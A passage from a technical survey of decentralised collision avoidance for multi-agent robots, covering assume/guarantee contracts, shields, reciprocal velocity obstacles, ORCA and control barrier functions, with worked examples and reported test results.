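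In *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants*, Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues (2022) found this error in a natural way of checking computer networks. Routers choose paths for data based on what their neighbours report. One can describe the paths each router should eventually settle on, then check each router while assuming that its neighbours match their descriptions. Every check can pass even when the real network settles on paths that the descriptions exclude.

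They repaired the method by adding time. A router's choice at one step depends on what its neighbours reported at the previous step, so the check can go step by step from the start. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses a similar argument for two robot controllers that rely on each other. If one controller has kept its promise so far, the other's assumption must hold for one more step. Neither controller then has to assume anything about what the other will do in the next step.

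For the drones, the engineer would have to prove that each drone starts in its own half, and that if both have stayed in their halves so far, neither can leave in the next step. The pair that leaves at the same time fails the second check.

Forbidding all circles would exclude some safe systems. For example, a ring road has no rearmost car, so the chain has no starting point. The cars can still avoid collisions if they start far enough apart and each always keeps enough distance to stop.

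### Certifying all promises together

Adalat and colleagues' method allows such circles. They write each promise as a formula in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always", "in the next step" and "until". A monitor for each promise tracks what has happened and enters a bad state once the promise is irreparably broken. To certify a contract, the algorithm works backwards through combined states, each made up of the joint state and the states of all monitors, much as for a central shield. It removes every combined state in which a promise is broken, then keeps removing those without suitable permission sets until the set W of remaining states no longer changes. Permission sets are suitable if they give each agent at least one action and every combination of permitted actions leads back into W.

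The final W is a fixed point, so another round would not change it. The algorithm certifies the contract if the starting state is in W and the promises together imply the safety requirement. It then selects permission sets for each state in W, preferring those with the most actions in total.

The soundness proof follows the same step-by-step pattern. The agents start in W, and every combination of permitted actions keeps them there, so no agent ever breaks a promise. Agent A relies on agent B only to choose from B's permission set, and the algorithm has checked A's actions against every action in that set.

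Since a permission set may contain a single action, W contains the same states as for a central shield that enforced the promises. Additional promises cannot make an unsafe state safe, but they affect which safe joint actions the agents keep. In the example with (1,1), if agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 has the right of way.

In the test environment Pressure Plate, for example, two agents, the holders, stand on plates that keep two doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the holders are free to leave, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways. In the certified contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may go through.

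### How the contracts performed

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. The last column of the table shows whether each environment allows ordinary shields, which permit only actions that are safe whatever the other agents do.

| Environment | Safety requirement | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Ordinary shields possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
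| Flatland | Two trains on a single track never deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to lift food that is too heavy for those present | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector | Agents' reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Unloaded robots don't keep blocking robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always go back | 2 | 1 | No |

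In Connector, agents draw paths across a grid. An agent that has reserved a route cannot force another agent off it, so only a promise by the other agent can keep the route clear. Where ordinary shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than those without and approached the performance of a shielded central controller.

The automatic search for contracts considered only short formulas. In Pressure Plate it examined just two candidates, so that result provides little evidence of how well the search finds good promises. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe policy remains available if at least one certified contract permits it, but they cannot guarantee that the search will find such a contract.

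The environments were also small, with two or three learning agents each. Their platoon had three cars, a top speed of 2 and a maximum gap of 20, whereas Brorholt and colleagues handled ten cars at realistic speeds. The fixed point covers the complete joint state, so it loses much of the computational advantage of checking agents separately. The chain rule is the better choice for a platoon because the cars have a natural order.

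### Dividing a penalty instead of the constraint

Some joint constraints are hard to divide into promises, such as a constraint on a payload that three robots push past an obstacle. Zheng and colleagues' *SafeDiSTL* method keeps this constraint whole and divides only the training penalty.

The method records the worst violation so far in each run. When this value rises by Δc, it gives agent i the cost

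cᵢ = N · Δc · wᵢ,

where N is the number of agents and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to how strongly a small change in that agent's current action would alter the safety of the whole run, including effects that appear later. If the worst violation rises by 0.3 and three robots have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their costs are 0.72, 0.09 and 0.09. The average is still 0.3, so the team's total penalty is the same as before.

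This lowers the cost of violations but provides no guarantees. With one obstacle, the trained robots kept the payload clear in 82% of runs and also reached the goal in 36%. With three obstacles, the figures fell to 17% and 3.5%.

A comparison with equal penalties suggests that dividing the penalty helps the robots finish the task more than it makes them safe. In the best version with equal penalties, robots facing three obstacles kept the payload clear in 71% of runs but delivered it safely in only 0.6%. Dividing the penalty raised safe deliveries to 3.5%, but the payload came too close to an obstacle far more often. Other agents therefore could not treat the behaviour of a robot trained this way as a promise.

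### What the agents must still agree on

Brorholt and colleagues describe their shields as needing no communication, which is true while the cars are driving, but somebody has to decide beforehand who promises what and in which order. The cars do not all need the same software, because each car's shield relies only on the promises of the cars behind it, and those cars may keep their promises by any method that works. This prior agreement is closer to a shared rule of priority than to a shared program.

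Like the individual shields of Melcer and colleagues, the permission sets in Adalat and colleagues' contracts are safe only in combination, so every agent must know which contract is active.

During training, a program chooses among the certified contracts. It runs each one for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, then more often chooses those with the highest recent team reward while still trying the others. The agents have to agree on every change of contract and may also exchange their scores. Adalat and colleagues acknowledge this communication and say the agents need none once they are in operation.

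Contracts may change only between episodes because each proof begins at a starting state. During an episode, the agents may be in a state outside the new contract's W. A simulator resets after every training episode, but cars in traffic have no comparable moment when they could all change contracts together.

Even with a fixed contract, each agent must be able to work out its own permission set from what it has observed. This is easy if the promise concerns the gap to the car in front, but harder if it concerns events out of sight. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, use contracts to divide a team's task into parts, such as opening gates for a teammate. Their agents learn through communication that a teammate has finished its part. Their main example does not involve collisions, since agents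 may share a cell.

### When an agent breaks its promise

Under the chain rule, the number of agents that lose their guarantees depends on the faulty agent's position in the order. Suppose car 4 has a faulty shield and hits car 5. The guarantees for cars 1 to 3 still hold, because each relies only on cars behind it. Cars 5 to 9 lose theirs, because each relies directly or indirectly on car 4. For example, car 5 stands still after the collision and can't control its gap to car 6, so car 6 may reverse into it.

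In a circular contract, every agent may rely on every other, so one broken promise can invalidate all the guarantees. If a holder in Pressure Plate steps off its plate, the door closes and may cut off the runner's way back. The combined state is then outside W, where the shields are not defined. Even agents that have kept their promises no longer have permission sets, so engineers would need to provide a separate fallback.

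A broken promise does not always show which agent was at fault. In Connector, the promise that a route stays clear formally belongs to the route's owner, but another agent can break it by driving onto the route.

Promises that agents keep only with some probability also become less useful as the group grows. Klukas and Neary give each promise a required success rate and a time limit, which suits tasks a team can retry. If each of the nine controlled cars in the platoon kept its promise on 99% of journeys, and failures were independent, all nine would do so on only about 91%.

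## Sharing the change of velocity between two agents

Engineers compute shields and contracts before the agents start, for a group whose members they know. In a reciprocal method, the agents do the computation during the encounter. Each agent makes part of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision and expects the other to make the rest. It calculates its own part from the positions, velocities and sizes it observes. Engineers don't have to know in advance which agents will meet, but every agent must use the same method.

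### Velocities that lead to a collision

Reciprocal methods build on the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities at which an agent would hit another one if the other kept its present velocity. Ship navigators have used the same geometry since at least 1903. For two discs A and B with positions p and radii r, the formula is simplest in terms of the relative velocity v = v_A − v_B, which is A's motion as seen from B:

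VO = { v : ‖p_A + v t − p_B‖ < r_A + r_B for some t between 0 and τ }.

The time horizon τ limits how far ahead the agents look.

Suppose two disc-shaped robots, A and B, each with a radius of 0.5 metres, drive straight at each other at 1 m/s, and their centres are 10 metres apart. Their relative speed is 2 m/s, so they touch after 4.5 seconds, when their centres are 1 metre apart. Without a time horizon, the velocity obstacle is a cone around the line from A to B, extending arcsin(1/10), or about 5.7°, to each side. A horizon of 10 seconds cuts off the tip of the cone, because robots with a relative speed below 0.9 m/s don't touch within that time. With a horizon of 3 seconds, the robots would not react until their centres were 7 metres apart.

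The current relative velocity lies exactly in the middle of the cone. Moving it out of the cone on either side takes a change of 2 × sin 5.7° = 0.2 m/s, nearly all of it sideways. Avoiding contact by braking alone would take 1.1 m/s.

### Why two agents that swerve turn back again

If B is a passive obstacle, A can make the whole change of 0.2 m/s and pass. If B uses the same method as A, each robot treats the other as passive and makes the whole change, so their relative velocity changes by twice as much as necessary.

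Besides being wasteful, this can make the robots oscillate. B chose its new velocity to be safe against A's old one, so A's old velocity is now safe again. A returns to it because it prefers to drive straight towards its goal. B does the same, and they are back on a collision course. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha show in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* that this cycle can keep repeating. The oscillation occurs even if both robots pick compatible sides from the start.

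### Making half of the change each

The reciprocal velocity obstacle, which van den Berg, Lin and Manocha introduced in that 2008 paper, removes the oscillation with a small modification. Instead of moving to a velocity outside the velocity obstacle, each agent moves to the average of that velocity and its current one. The velocities v′ that A must avoid are then

RVO = { v′ : 2v′ − v_A − v_B ∈ VO }.

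In the head-on example, each robot changes its velocity by 0.1 m/s. The definition depends on the two current velocities only through their sum. If A adds a change to its velocity and B subtracts the same change from its own, the sum stays the same, so the set of forbidden velocities does too. A's old velocity therefore remains forbidden, and A has no reason to return to it.

The safety proof also requires the points 2v_A′ − v_A − v_B and v_A + v_B − 2v_B′ to be on the same side of the cone. A's choice keeps the first point out of the cone, and B's choice keeps out the second. The new relative velocity v_A′ − v_B′ is the midpoint between them. If both points are on the same side of the cone, so is their midpoint. If they are on opposite sides, the midpoint can be inside the cone, in which case the agents collide even though each has obeyed the rule.

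The robots can also divide the change unequally, with A taking a share α and B the remaining 1 − α, for example because B carries a fragile load. With α = 0.75, A would change its velocity by 0.15 m/s and B by 0.05 m/s. Both must know the division, because if each believes that the other takes three quarters, together they make only half of the necessary change.

### From cones to half-planes

The same group published a successor in 2011, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which gives each agent a half-plane of permitted velocities. Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues (2025), in *RVC-NMPC*, a controller for fast drones, use the following construction:

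1. Find the point on the boundary of the velocity obstacle that is closest to the current relative velocity. The vector u leads from the relative velocity to this point, so it is the smallest change that avoids a collision within τ.
2. Let n be the vector of length 1 that points straight out of the velocity obstacle at this point.
3. Permit A every velocity v that satisfies (v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0.

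B's half-plane follows from the same formula with −u and −n. If A and B choose v_A′ and v_B′ from their half-planes, adding the two conditions gives

(v_A′ − v_B′ − (v_A − v_B + u)) · n ≥ 0.

The new relative velocity is therefore on or beyond the line tangent to the velocity obstacle at the boundary point. The obstacle is convex, so it lies entirely on the other side of this line, and the agents cannot collide within τ if they keep their new velocities.

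Any velocity in A's half-plane is safe with any velocity in B's, so the half-planes satisfy the product condition for permission sets. Each agent can derive both half-planes from what it observes, so no central program has to compute them. If the agents are not on a collision course, the same formula lets each use up half of the remaining margin.

An agent with several neighbours has one half-plane for each. From the velocities that lie in all of them and respect its speed limit, it chooses the one closest to its preferred velocity, which usually points towards its goal:

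minimize ‖v − v_pref‖ subject to (v − (v_A + ½uⱼ)) · nⱼ ≥ 0 for every neighbour j, and ‖v‖ ≤ v_max.

Roboticists call this a linear program because the half-planes are linear constraints, although the distance being minimized is not linear. On flat ground the problem has only two unknowns, regardless of the number of neighbours, so an agent can solve it many times per second. In crowded cases the problem may have no solution.

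The two robots have velocities (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the first coordinate is A's direction of travel and the second is A's left. If A turns left, u is about (−0.02, 0.2), so the new velocities are (0.99, 0.1) and (−0.99, −0.1). After 5 seconds, each robot has moved half a metre sideways and their centres are 1 metre apart. They just graze each other, so a real system would add a margin to the radii.

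### Agreeing on a side

The left and right edges of the cone are equally close in this example, so there are two possible vectors u, and the robots have to break the tie in the same way. If both are programmed to turn to their own left, they move apart and pass, because they face each other.

If B's program contains the opposite rule, both robots move towards the same wall of the corridor at 0.1 m/s. Their sideways velocities cancel out, so the relative velocity still points straight at B and has only fallen from 2 to 1.98 m/s. At the next update they face the same tie at a shorter distance, and each adds roughly another 0.1 m/s in the same direction. Unless something breaks the symmetry, they drift sideways together until they collide.

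Exact ties are rare outside simulations, but measurement errors can cause the same disagreement when the two edges are almost equally close. A may measure its left as slightly better while B measures its right as slightly better.

Robots that use reciprocal velocity obstacles can also choose incompatible sides when their measurements are perfect. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two agents choose compatible sides if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one, but in practice agents pick the one closest to their preferred velocity. In *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, Snape, van den Berg and colleagues describe two situations in which this can lead to incompatible choices: a robot's goal may lie in a different direction from its current motion, or a third robot may block the side it would otherwise choose. The result is a "reciprocal dance", like two pedestrians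 repeatedly stepping the same way in a corridor, and in extreme cases it never ends. ORCA avoids the problem with preferred velocities because it calculates u from the current velocities and only then takes the preferred ones into account.

Snape and colleagues instead require a larger change of velocity from an agent that passes on the wrong side. If A's velocity is to the right of the cone's centreline, A should pass on the right. It then needs to make only half of the change to pass on that side, but the whole change to pass on the left. A velocity exactly on the centreline counts as left in their algorithm, so two robots that run it and meet head-on both turn left. The robots can still start off on the wrong sides, but they can correct this at a later step.

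A test of hybrid reciprocal velocity obstacles used five small wheeled robots that crossed a circle at the same time. Oscillations made the paths waver with velocity obstacles, and reciprocal dances made them waver at the beginning with reciprocal velocity obstacles. The hybrid version showed neither problem. All five robots received their positions from one overhead camera with an error below 1 centimetre, so the test provides little evidence about robots whose own sensors disagree.

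### What the guarantee assumes

ORCA's proof assumes that both agents use the same method, the same shares and the same rule for ties. ORCA therefore needs the highest of the three levels of prior agreement, even though the agents never exchange messages.

The proof also requires exact knowledge of positions, velocities and radii. If both robots in the example underestimate the combined radius by 10%, they aim to pass with their centres 0.9 metres apart, so they touch. Snape and colleagues continuously estimate the measurement error and widen the forbidden cone by one standard deviation. This makes contact less likely but can't rule it out, because errors often exceed one standard deviation.

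Finally, the agents must be able to change their velocities instantly. Real robots need time to accelerate, and many of the agents they meet don't use ORCA.

### When the other agent does not reciprocate

Suppose A makes its half of the change and B keeps its velocity. If A did nothing more, the robots' centres would pass about 0.5 metres apart, and the robots would collide. But at the next update A measures both velocities again, finds that roughly 0.1 m/s of the change is still missing, and makes half of that. It halves the remaining error at each update. With ten updates per second, only about 0.006 m/s is missing after half a second, when the robots are still 9 metres apart.

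A single agent that doesn't reciprocate is thus a fairly mild problem at long range. It becomes serious when the agents notice each other late, when A cannot turn quickly, or when other neighbours leave A with little room to compensate.

A robot that knows its neighbour is passive can avoid a collision by making the whole change of velocity itself. Snape and colleagues tested this with one robot that drove at constant velocity across the paths of three others. Two of them sped up and crossed in front of it, and the third slowed down and crossed behind. However, the three robots already knew which one was passive, and the method has no way of finding this out.

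More recent methods adjust the shares during the encounter. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that VR-ORCA bases the shares on how the neighbouring agents are arranged, while AVOCADO estimates how cooperative each neighbour is. Estimating cooperation takes time, and if the robot overestimates it, the robot again takes too small a share.

### When agents cannot change velocity instantly

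Even two cooperative robots can collide if they are slow to accelerate. Suppose each robot in the example can accelerate sideways at only 0.05 m/s². It needs 2 seconds to reach 0.1 m/s, and by then it is 0.1 metres short of the position assumed in the formula. If the robots make no further correction, their centres pass about 0.8 metres apart instead of 1 metre, and they collide.

Van den Berg and colleagues let an agent choose only among the velocities it can reach in one time step. The agent can then carry out every command, but its options may no longer include a velocity that prevents a collision.

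Krátký and colleagues put the ORCA half-planes into a controller that simulates the drone's full dynamics over a short period ahead and plans the thrust of each rotor. The velocity may vary during this period. Since the average of several velocities in a half-plane is also in the half-plane, one set of constraints can cover the whole plan. The controller drops a constraint once the two drones would have passed each other, which is after 5 seconds in the head-on example. In a test with ten drones crossing a circle, this reduced the flight time by 11%. The constraints are soft, so the controller may violate them, for a high penalty, if it finds no other plan.

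For this reason, Krátký and colleagues offer no proof of safety and rely on tests. In three simulated hours, ten drones flew to more than 50,000 random goals in an area of 20 by 20 metres, at up to 25.9 m/s, without a collision. The controller left a generous margin by treating each drone's radius as 1 metre instead of the actual 0.25 metres. The distance between drones dropped sharply on a few occasions, most critically when a drone already accelerating as hard as it could to avoid one neighbour had to avoid another.

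The method depends on recent data. In simulations with four drones, collisions increased significantly when information about the other drones was more than 100 milliseconds old or arrived fewer than ten times per second. Onboard sensors could supply this information. In all nine real flights, however, three drones sent one another their positions and velocities over Wi-Fi, so these flights did not test avoidance without communication.

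*Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance*, by Studt and Schildbach (2026), offers a proof for agents that have realistic dynamics and observe only one another's current states. Each agent has a circular region, or a ball in three dimensions, in which it can always come to a safe stop. At every step it plans two trajectories that begin with the same action. One leads towards its goal, and the other is a fallback manoeuvre that stays inside the region. As an agent moves, a common rule either shifts its region or leaves it in place, so that no two regions ever overlap.

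The agents no longer have to split a change of velocity, but they must still agree on the same rules in advance, because each agent has to reconstruct every other agent's region from that agent's observed state and previous region. The proof also assumes that the model describes every agent's motion exactly, so it does not cover the effects of a gust of wind or a worn tyre.

### Measurements among agents that ignore the robot

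Gao and colleagues tested several methods with both problems at once. A simulated robot had to cross a 25-by-25-metre square that contained 10, 20 or 30 moving obstacles. The obstacles avoided one another but did not react to the robot, and the robot's acceleration was limited. They ran each method on the same 100 random situations at each density. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without a collision.

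Besides ORCA and AVOCADO, the methods included AVO, which accounts for how a robot with limited acceleration approaches a new velocity, and SICNav, which plans the robot's path together with a prediction of how its neighbours will react. Gao and colleagues' own method, GAO, calculates which accelerations, rather than which velocities, would lead to a collision. It then applies a half-plane of permitted accelerations for each obstacle and makes the robot responsible for all of the avoidance.

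| Method | 10 obstacles | 20 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| AVO | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| AVOCADO | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| SICNav | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| GAO | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Missing reciprocity, inertia and the lack of space all contributed to ORCA's decline from 97% to 67%. At 20 obstacles, AVO failed in 2 runs and ORCA in 14, which suggests that inertia caused a large part of ORCA's difficulty at this density. AVOCADO's estimate of cooperation brought no visible advantage over AVO with 20 obstacles, and its lead of 4 percentage points over AVO with 30 is too small to be conclusive after 100 runs.

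GAO performed best in the denser settings, but its developers ran the comparison. Its half-plane constraints guarantee safety only while the robot can satisfy all of them and the obstacles keep the accelerations the robot assumes. When the constraints conflict, GAO softens them, and Gao and colleagues do not claim the practical controller is always safe.

Gao and colleagues also tested cooperative groups in which every agent ran the same method and had to reach the opposite side of a circle. With ORCA, groups of 4, 8 and 12 agents crossed without a collision, but the group of 12 took 22.1 seconds, compared with 13.3 seconds with GAO. SICNav, which had done well among obstacles that ignored it, had collisions with all three group sizes. It predicts that its neighbours will follow ORCA, but here they were running SICNav. Gao and colleagues think this mismatch may have contributed to the collisions.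 If so, running the same program on every agent is not enough to prevent collisions when that program predicts that the others will behave differently from itself.

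## Sharing a minimum-distance constraint between two agents

ORCA excludes velocities that would lead to a collision within a chosen time. A control barrier function sets a simpler constraint. It limits how fast two agents can approach each other, and this limit falls to zero as they reach their minimum distance. Each agent needs to observe only the other's position, but the two must still divide the permitted approach speed between them.

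### A speed limit that depends on distance

For two agents with positions xᵢ and xⱼ and a minimum distance R, Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, use the function

h = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − R².

It is positive when the agents are farther apart than R, zero when they are exactly R apart, and negative when they are too close. The agents must choose velocities that satisfy

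ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The value of h may fall, but no faster than γ times its current size.

This condition keeps h from becoming negative. The derivative of the product h·e^(γt) is e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), and the condition keeps this at zero or above. The product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), which means that

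h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

If h starts out positive, it can get ever closer to zero but never reaches it.

Suppose two robots are 2 metres apart, R is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second. Then h = 4 − 1 = 3. If the robots approach each other at a combined speed of c, the squared distance falls at 2 × 2 × c = 4c. The condition requires 4c ≤ 3, so c can be at most 0.75 m/s. At a distance of 1.5 metres the limit is 0.42 m/s, and at 1.1 metres it is 0.10 m/s. Robots that start 2 metres apart and always approach at the limit are 1.45 metres apart after one second and 1.07 metres apart after three.

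The limit applies only to motion along the line between the robots, so either one may move perpendicular to that line at any speed. As with ORCA, each robot has a half-plane of permitted velocities and picks the velocity in it that is closest to its preferred velocity.

### Dividing the limit

If the robots control their velocities u directly, then ḣ = 2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ), and the condition becomes

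−2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·uᵢ + 2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·uⱼ ≤ γh.

The first term depends on the velocity of agent i and the second on the velocity of agent j. Lyu and colleagues therefore split the condition in two, with a weight w for each agent:

−2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·uᵢ ≤ wᵢγh  and  2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·uⱼ ≤ wⱼγh.

Adding the two inequalities gives −ḣ ≤ (wᵢ + wⱼ)γh. If the weights sum to at most one, the original condition holds and the pair is safe. The two half-planes then satisfy the product condition, as ORCA's do.

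With equal weights, each robot in the example may approach the other at up to 0.375 m/s. A weight is an agent's share of the permitted approach speed, not of the work of avoiding a collision, so the agent with the larger weight has more freedom.

### Weights that sum to more than one

If both robots use the whole limit, each may approach at 0.75 m/s, so together they can close the gap at 1.5 m/s. Adding their inequalities gives ḣ ≥ −2γh. This is the same condition with 2γ in place of γ, so the same proof shows that h never becomes negative.

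A disagreement about shares is thus less dangerous here than with ORCA, where two robots can collide if each makes too small a part of the change. Once the robots are R apart, the allowed approach speed is zero, so each robot must stop approaching whatever weight it uses.

However, this argument assumes that the robots adjust their velocities continuously. If they hold their velocities constant for an interval T between updates, h can fall to h(0)·(1 − WγT), where W is the sum of the weights. h is guaranteed to stay non-negative only if T is at most 1/(Wγ), which is 1 second for equal shares but half a second if both robots claim the whole limit. With updates every 0.6 seconds, two robots that both claim the whole limit move from 2 metres apart to 1.1 metres in the first interval and 0.99 metres in the second, which is too close.

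Slow braking has a similar effect. Suppose each robot can brake at no more than 0.3 m/s². A pair closing at 0.75 m/s needs 0.47 metres to stop, less than the 1 metre available, but a pair closing at 1.5 m/s needs almost 1.9 metres. Equal shares don't solve this problem at longer range either. At a distance of 10 metres, the condition permits a combined speed of 4.95 m/s, and these robots need about 20 metres to stop from that speed.

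### When the other agent keeps approaching

Suppose robot B drives towards A at 1 m/s regardless of what A does. When they are 2 metres apart, the pair may close at no more than 0.75 m/s, so A has to retreat at 0.25 m/s or more. But its half share permits it to approach at 0.375 m/s. If A keeps using this share in full, the robots reach their minimum distance after about 0.84 seconds. If A stood still, they would reach it after 1 second. The half share never requires A to retreat while h is positive, because it depends on B to stop approaching too.

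A can protect itself if it measures B's velocity and satisfies the whole condition on its own. It then has to retreat at 0.58 m/s when the robots are 1.5 metres apart and at 1 m/s when they reach the minimum distance. If A is slower than B or has a wall behind it, backing away is not enough, and A needs a method that accounts for the worst case earlier.

Two robots that both apply this rule can alternate between approaching and stopping. If each sees the other standing still, both approach at 0.75 m/s. At the next update, each sees the other using the entire limit, so both stop, and the cycle repeats. This resembles the oscillation that occurs when two agents using ordinary velocity obstacles both swerve.

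### Agents that control their acceleration

Vehicles that need time to accelerate cannot always obey a condition on velocity. Their controllers choose an acceleration, which affects the second derivative of h. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020) therefore uses a condition of the form

ḧ + l₁ḣ + l₀h ≥ 0,

with constants l₁ and l₀ that make it equivalent to applying the first condition twice. The value of h may fall only at a limited rate, and the margin by which h meets that limit may itself shrink only at a limited rate. The vehicles must satisfy the limit on ḣ at the start.

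With this condition, it is no longer harmless for both agents to claim the whole allowance. Each agent assumes that the other's acceleration is zero and chooses its own accordingly. The second derivative of h contains the term 2‖v‖², where v is the relative velocity, and both agents count this term in full. Adding their two inequalities gives

ḧ + 2l₁ḣ + 2l₀h ≥ −2‖v‖².

The right side is negative whenever the agents move relative to each other, so the sum no longer guarantees that h stays positive. In a simulation, two agents with this policy collided when both judged it safe to accelerate, even though they updated their decisions every 50 milliseconds.

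Giving each agent half of the allowance restores the guarantee as long as each can find an acceleration that satisfies its constraints. With more than two agents, the constraints for different neighbours can conflict, and an agent may then have no acceleration that satisfies them all.

In a third policy, the predictor-corrector, each agent calculates accelerations for all the agents and carries out its own. It then compares the others' actual accelerations, which it must be able to measure or estimate, with those it calculated. It treats the difference as a disturbance and corrects for it at the next step. Santillo and Jankovic, who developed this policy, proved for two agents that the remaining error shrinks as the time between updates gets shorter. If one of the two does not cooperate, the other takes full responsibility for keeping the minimum distance.

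Each policy was tested from the same 100 random starting positions, with five agents in a circular area. The average times exclude trials in which the agents blocked one another and never arrived.

| Policy | Average time until all agents arrived | Trials in which agents never arrived | Trials with no permitted acceleration at some point | Lowest h in any trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 13.0 s | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |
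| Full responsibility for each agent | 17.4 s | 3 | 27 | −2.84 |
| Half shares | 17.3 s | 4 | 32 | −1.53 |
| Predictor-corrector | 12.8 s | 0 | 0 | −0.015 |

The tiny violation under the central controller came from the 50-millisecond update interval and disappeared with shorter intervals. The violations under full responsibility and half shares were much larger, mainly because the agents could not satisfy all their constraints. Enlarging the agents' radii in the calculation removed these violations, but with full responsibility the number of trials in which agents never arrived rose from 3 to 11. There is no general proof that the predictor-corrector is safe for five agents.

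### Shares based on selfishness

Equal shares treat all agents alike, even if one is in a hurry and the other is willing to wait. Lyu and colleagues instead give each agent a preference score θ, which is low for selfish agents and high for altruistic ones. They calculate an angle and a weight from the scores of both agents:

φᵢ = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ) × 90°,  wᵢ = cos²φᵢ.

The two angles add up to 90°, so the weights are cos²φᵢ and sin²φᵢ, which sum to one. If A has a score of 1 and B a score of 3, A's angle is 22.5° and the weights are 0.85 and 0.15. In the example with robots 2 metres apart, A may approach at 0.64 m/s and B at 0.11 m/s. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so two very selfish agents get equal shares, as do two very altruistic ones.

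Giving two agents unequal shares of the constraint can settle which one goes first. In a simulated motorway merge, two cars that started at the same distance from the merging point blocked each other when their selfishness scores were equal. When the scores differed, the more selfish car went first. However, the safety proof covers agents that control their velocity, and the simulated cars controlled their acceleration.

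In another simulation, six agents had to cross a circle and swap places. With equal shares, they took 2.5 seconds to resolve a jam by slowly rotating around the centre. When three agents were more selfish than the others, the jam took 1.33 seconds to resolve, because the altruistic agents moved to an outer ring and left more room. Lyu and colleagues report that unequal shares cut the time to resolve the jam by 46.8% and the time for the whole task by 33%. Both percentages match this one pair of runs, so they are weak evidence about other situations.

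The algorithm takes the scores as inputs rather than inferring them from behaviour. Lyu and colleagues cite Schwarting and colleagues, who estimate human drivers' preferences during an encounter but use them to predict the drivers' paths, not to set shares. If agents estimated the scores themselves, two velocity-controlled agents with different estimates could have weights that sum to more than one, which is safe if updates are frequent enough. But if A wrongly concludes that B is altruistic, and B is not following the condition at all, no positive weight makes A retreat in time.

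### Barrier functions that agents learn

The formula for h is simple because it ignores speed. For drones with complicated dynamics, engineers would need a function that is negative whenever two drones are moving too fast to avoid each other, even if they are still far apart. Such functions are difficult to derive by hand. Qin and colleagues train two neural networks together, one to represent the barrier function and the other to represent the policy.

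The training procedure penalizes the barrier function for being negative in starting states, for being non-negative in dangerous states, and for falling faster than permitted wherever it is non-negative. The first two penalties depend only on the barrier function, but the third also depends on the policy, so training adjusts both networks together. A smaller fourth penalty keeps the policy close to a conventional controller that steers towards the goal. The data come from simulations with the current policy, and the procedure collects new data after each round of training.

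In a test with two drones, the learned function was negative both when they were too close and when they were approaching each other fast. It had learned to account for braking distance, which the simple formula leaves out. The agents learn to share the work of avoiding collisions without explicit weights, through simulations in which all of them run policies from the same training.

During flight, each drone checks whether its planned action satisfies the learned condition and adjusts the action if it does not. With 1,024 drones in a simulated maze, this raised the safety rate from 97.4% to 99.6%. The safety rate is the average proportion of time a drone spends at a safe distance from the others. At 99.6%, four or five of the 1,024 drones are too close to another at a typical moment.

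The proof by Qin and colleagues requires the three conditions to hold in every possible state, but training checks them only in a sample of states. A second theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that a new run violates the conditions. It assumes that the networks satisfy them with a margin on all training runs and that new runs come from the same distribution as the training runs. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a numerical collision probability for a given fleet.

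The assumption about the distribution is hard to meet because changing the policy also changes which states the drones encounter. Qin and colleagues argue that this shift becomes negligible after enough rounds of training, but they leave a systematic analysis to future work and state that their method cannot guarantee complete safety. A learned certificate is therefore evidence that violations are rare in conditions like those in training, and it does not cover neighbours that follow a different policy.

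### Learning to coordinate above a fixed safety layer

More recent methods let agents learn where to go but leave the distance constraint to a controller with a known formula. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated cars. A learned policy chooses one of five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, changing lanes to the left, or changing lanes to the right. A second layer carries out the skill by choosing acceleration and steering subject to barrier conditions. This layer's parameters, such as how quickly the barrier function may decrease, are also learned. Each car takes responsibility for the whole condition, using the other car's observed velocity, so there are no weights dividing responsibility between them.

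The tests covered five traffic scenes with 15 to 40 cars each. Between 97% and 99% of the cars reached their destinations. With the best of four other learning methods in each scene, the share ranged from 11% at a toll plaza to 85% at a roundabout. These methods used only penalties to discourage collisions, and increasing the penalties did not consistently help.

The barrier conditions accounted for much of the difference. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the second layer with an ordinary controller, no car arrived in four of the five scenes, and 14% of cars arrived in the fifth. When they kept the barrier conditions but chose the skills at random, 65% to 94% arrived.

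The safety theorem assumes that the cars satisfy the barrier conditions at every step, but it does not show that a car with limited braking and steering can always do so. The controller uses a simplified model of the car, while the simulator uses more realistic physics. The 1% to 3% of cars that failed to arrive include some that left the road or got stuck, so this figure is not a collision rate.

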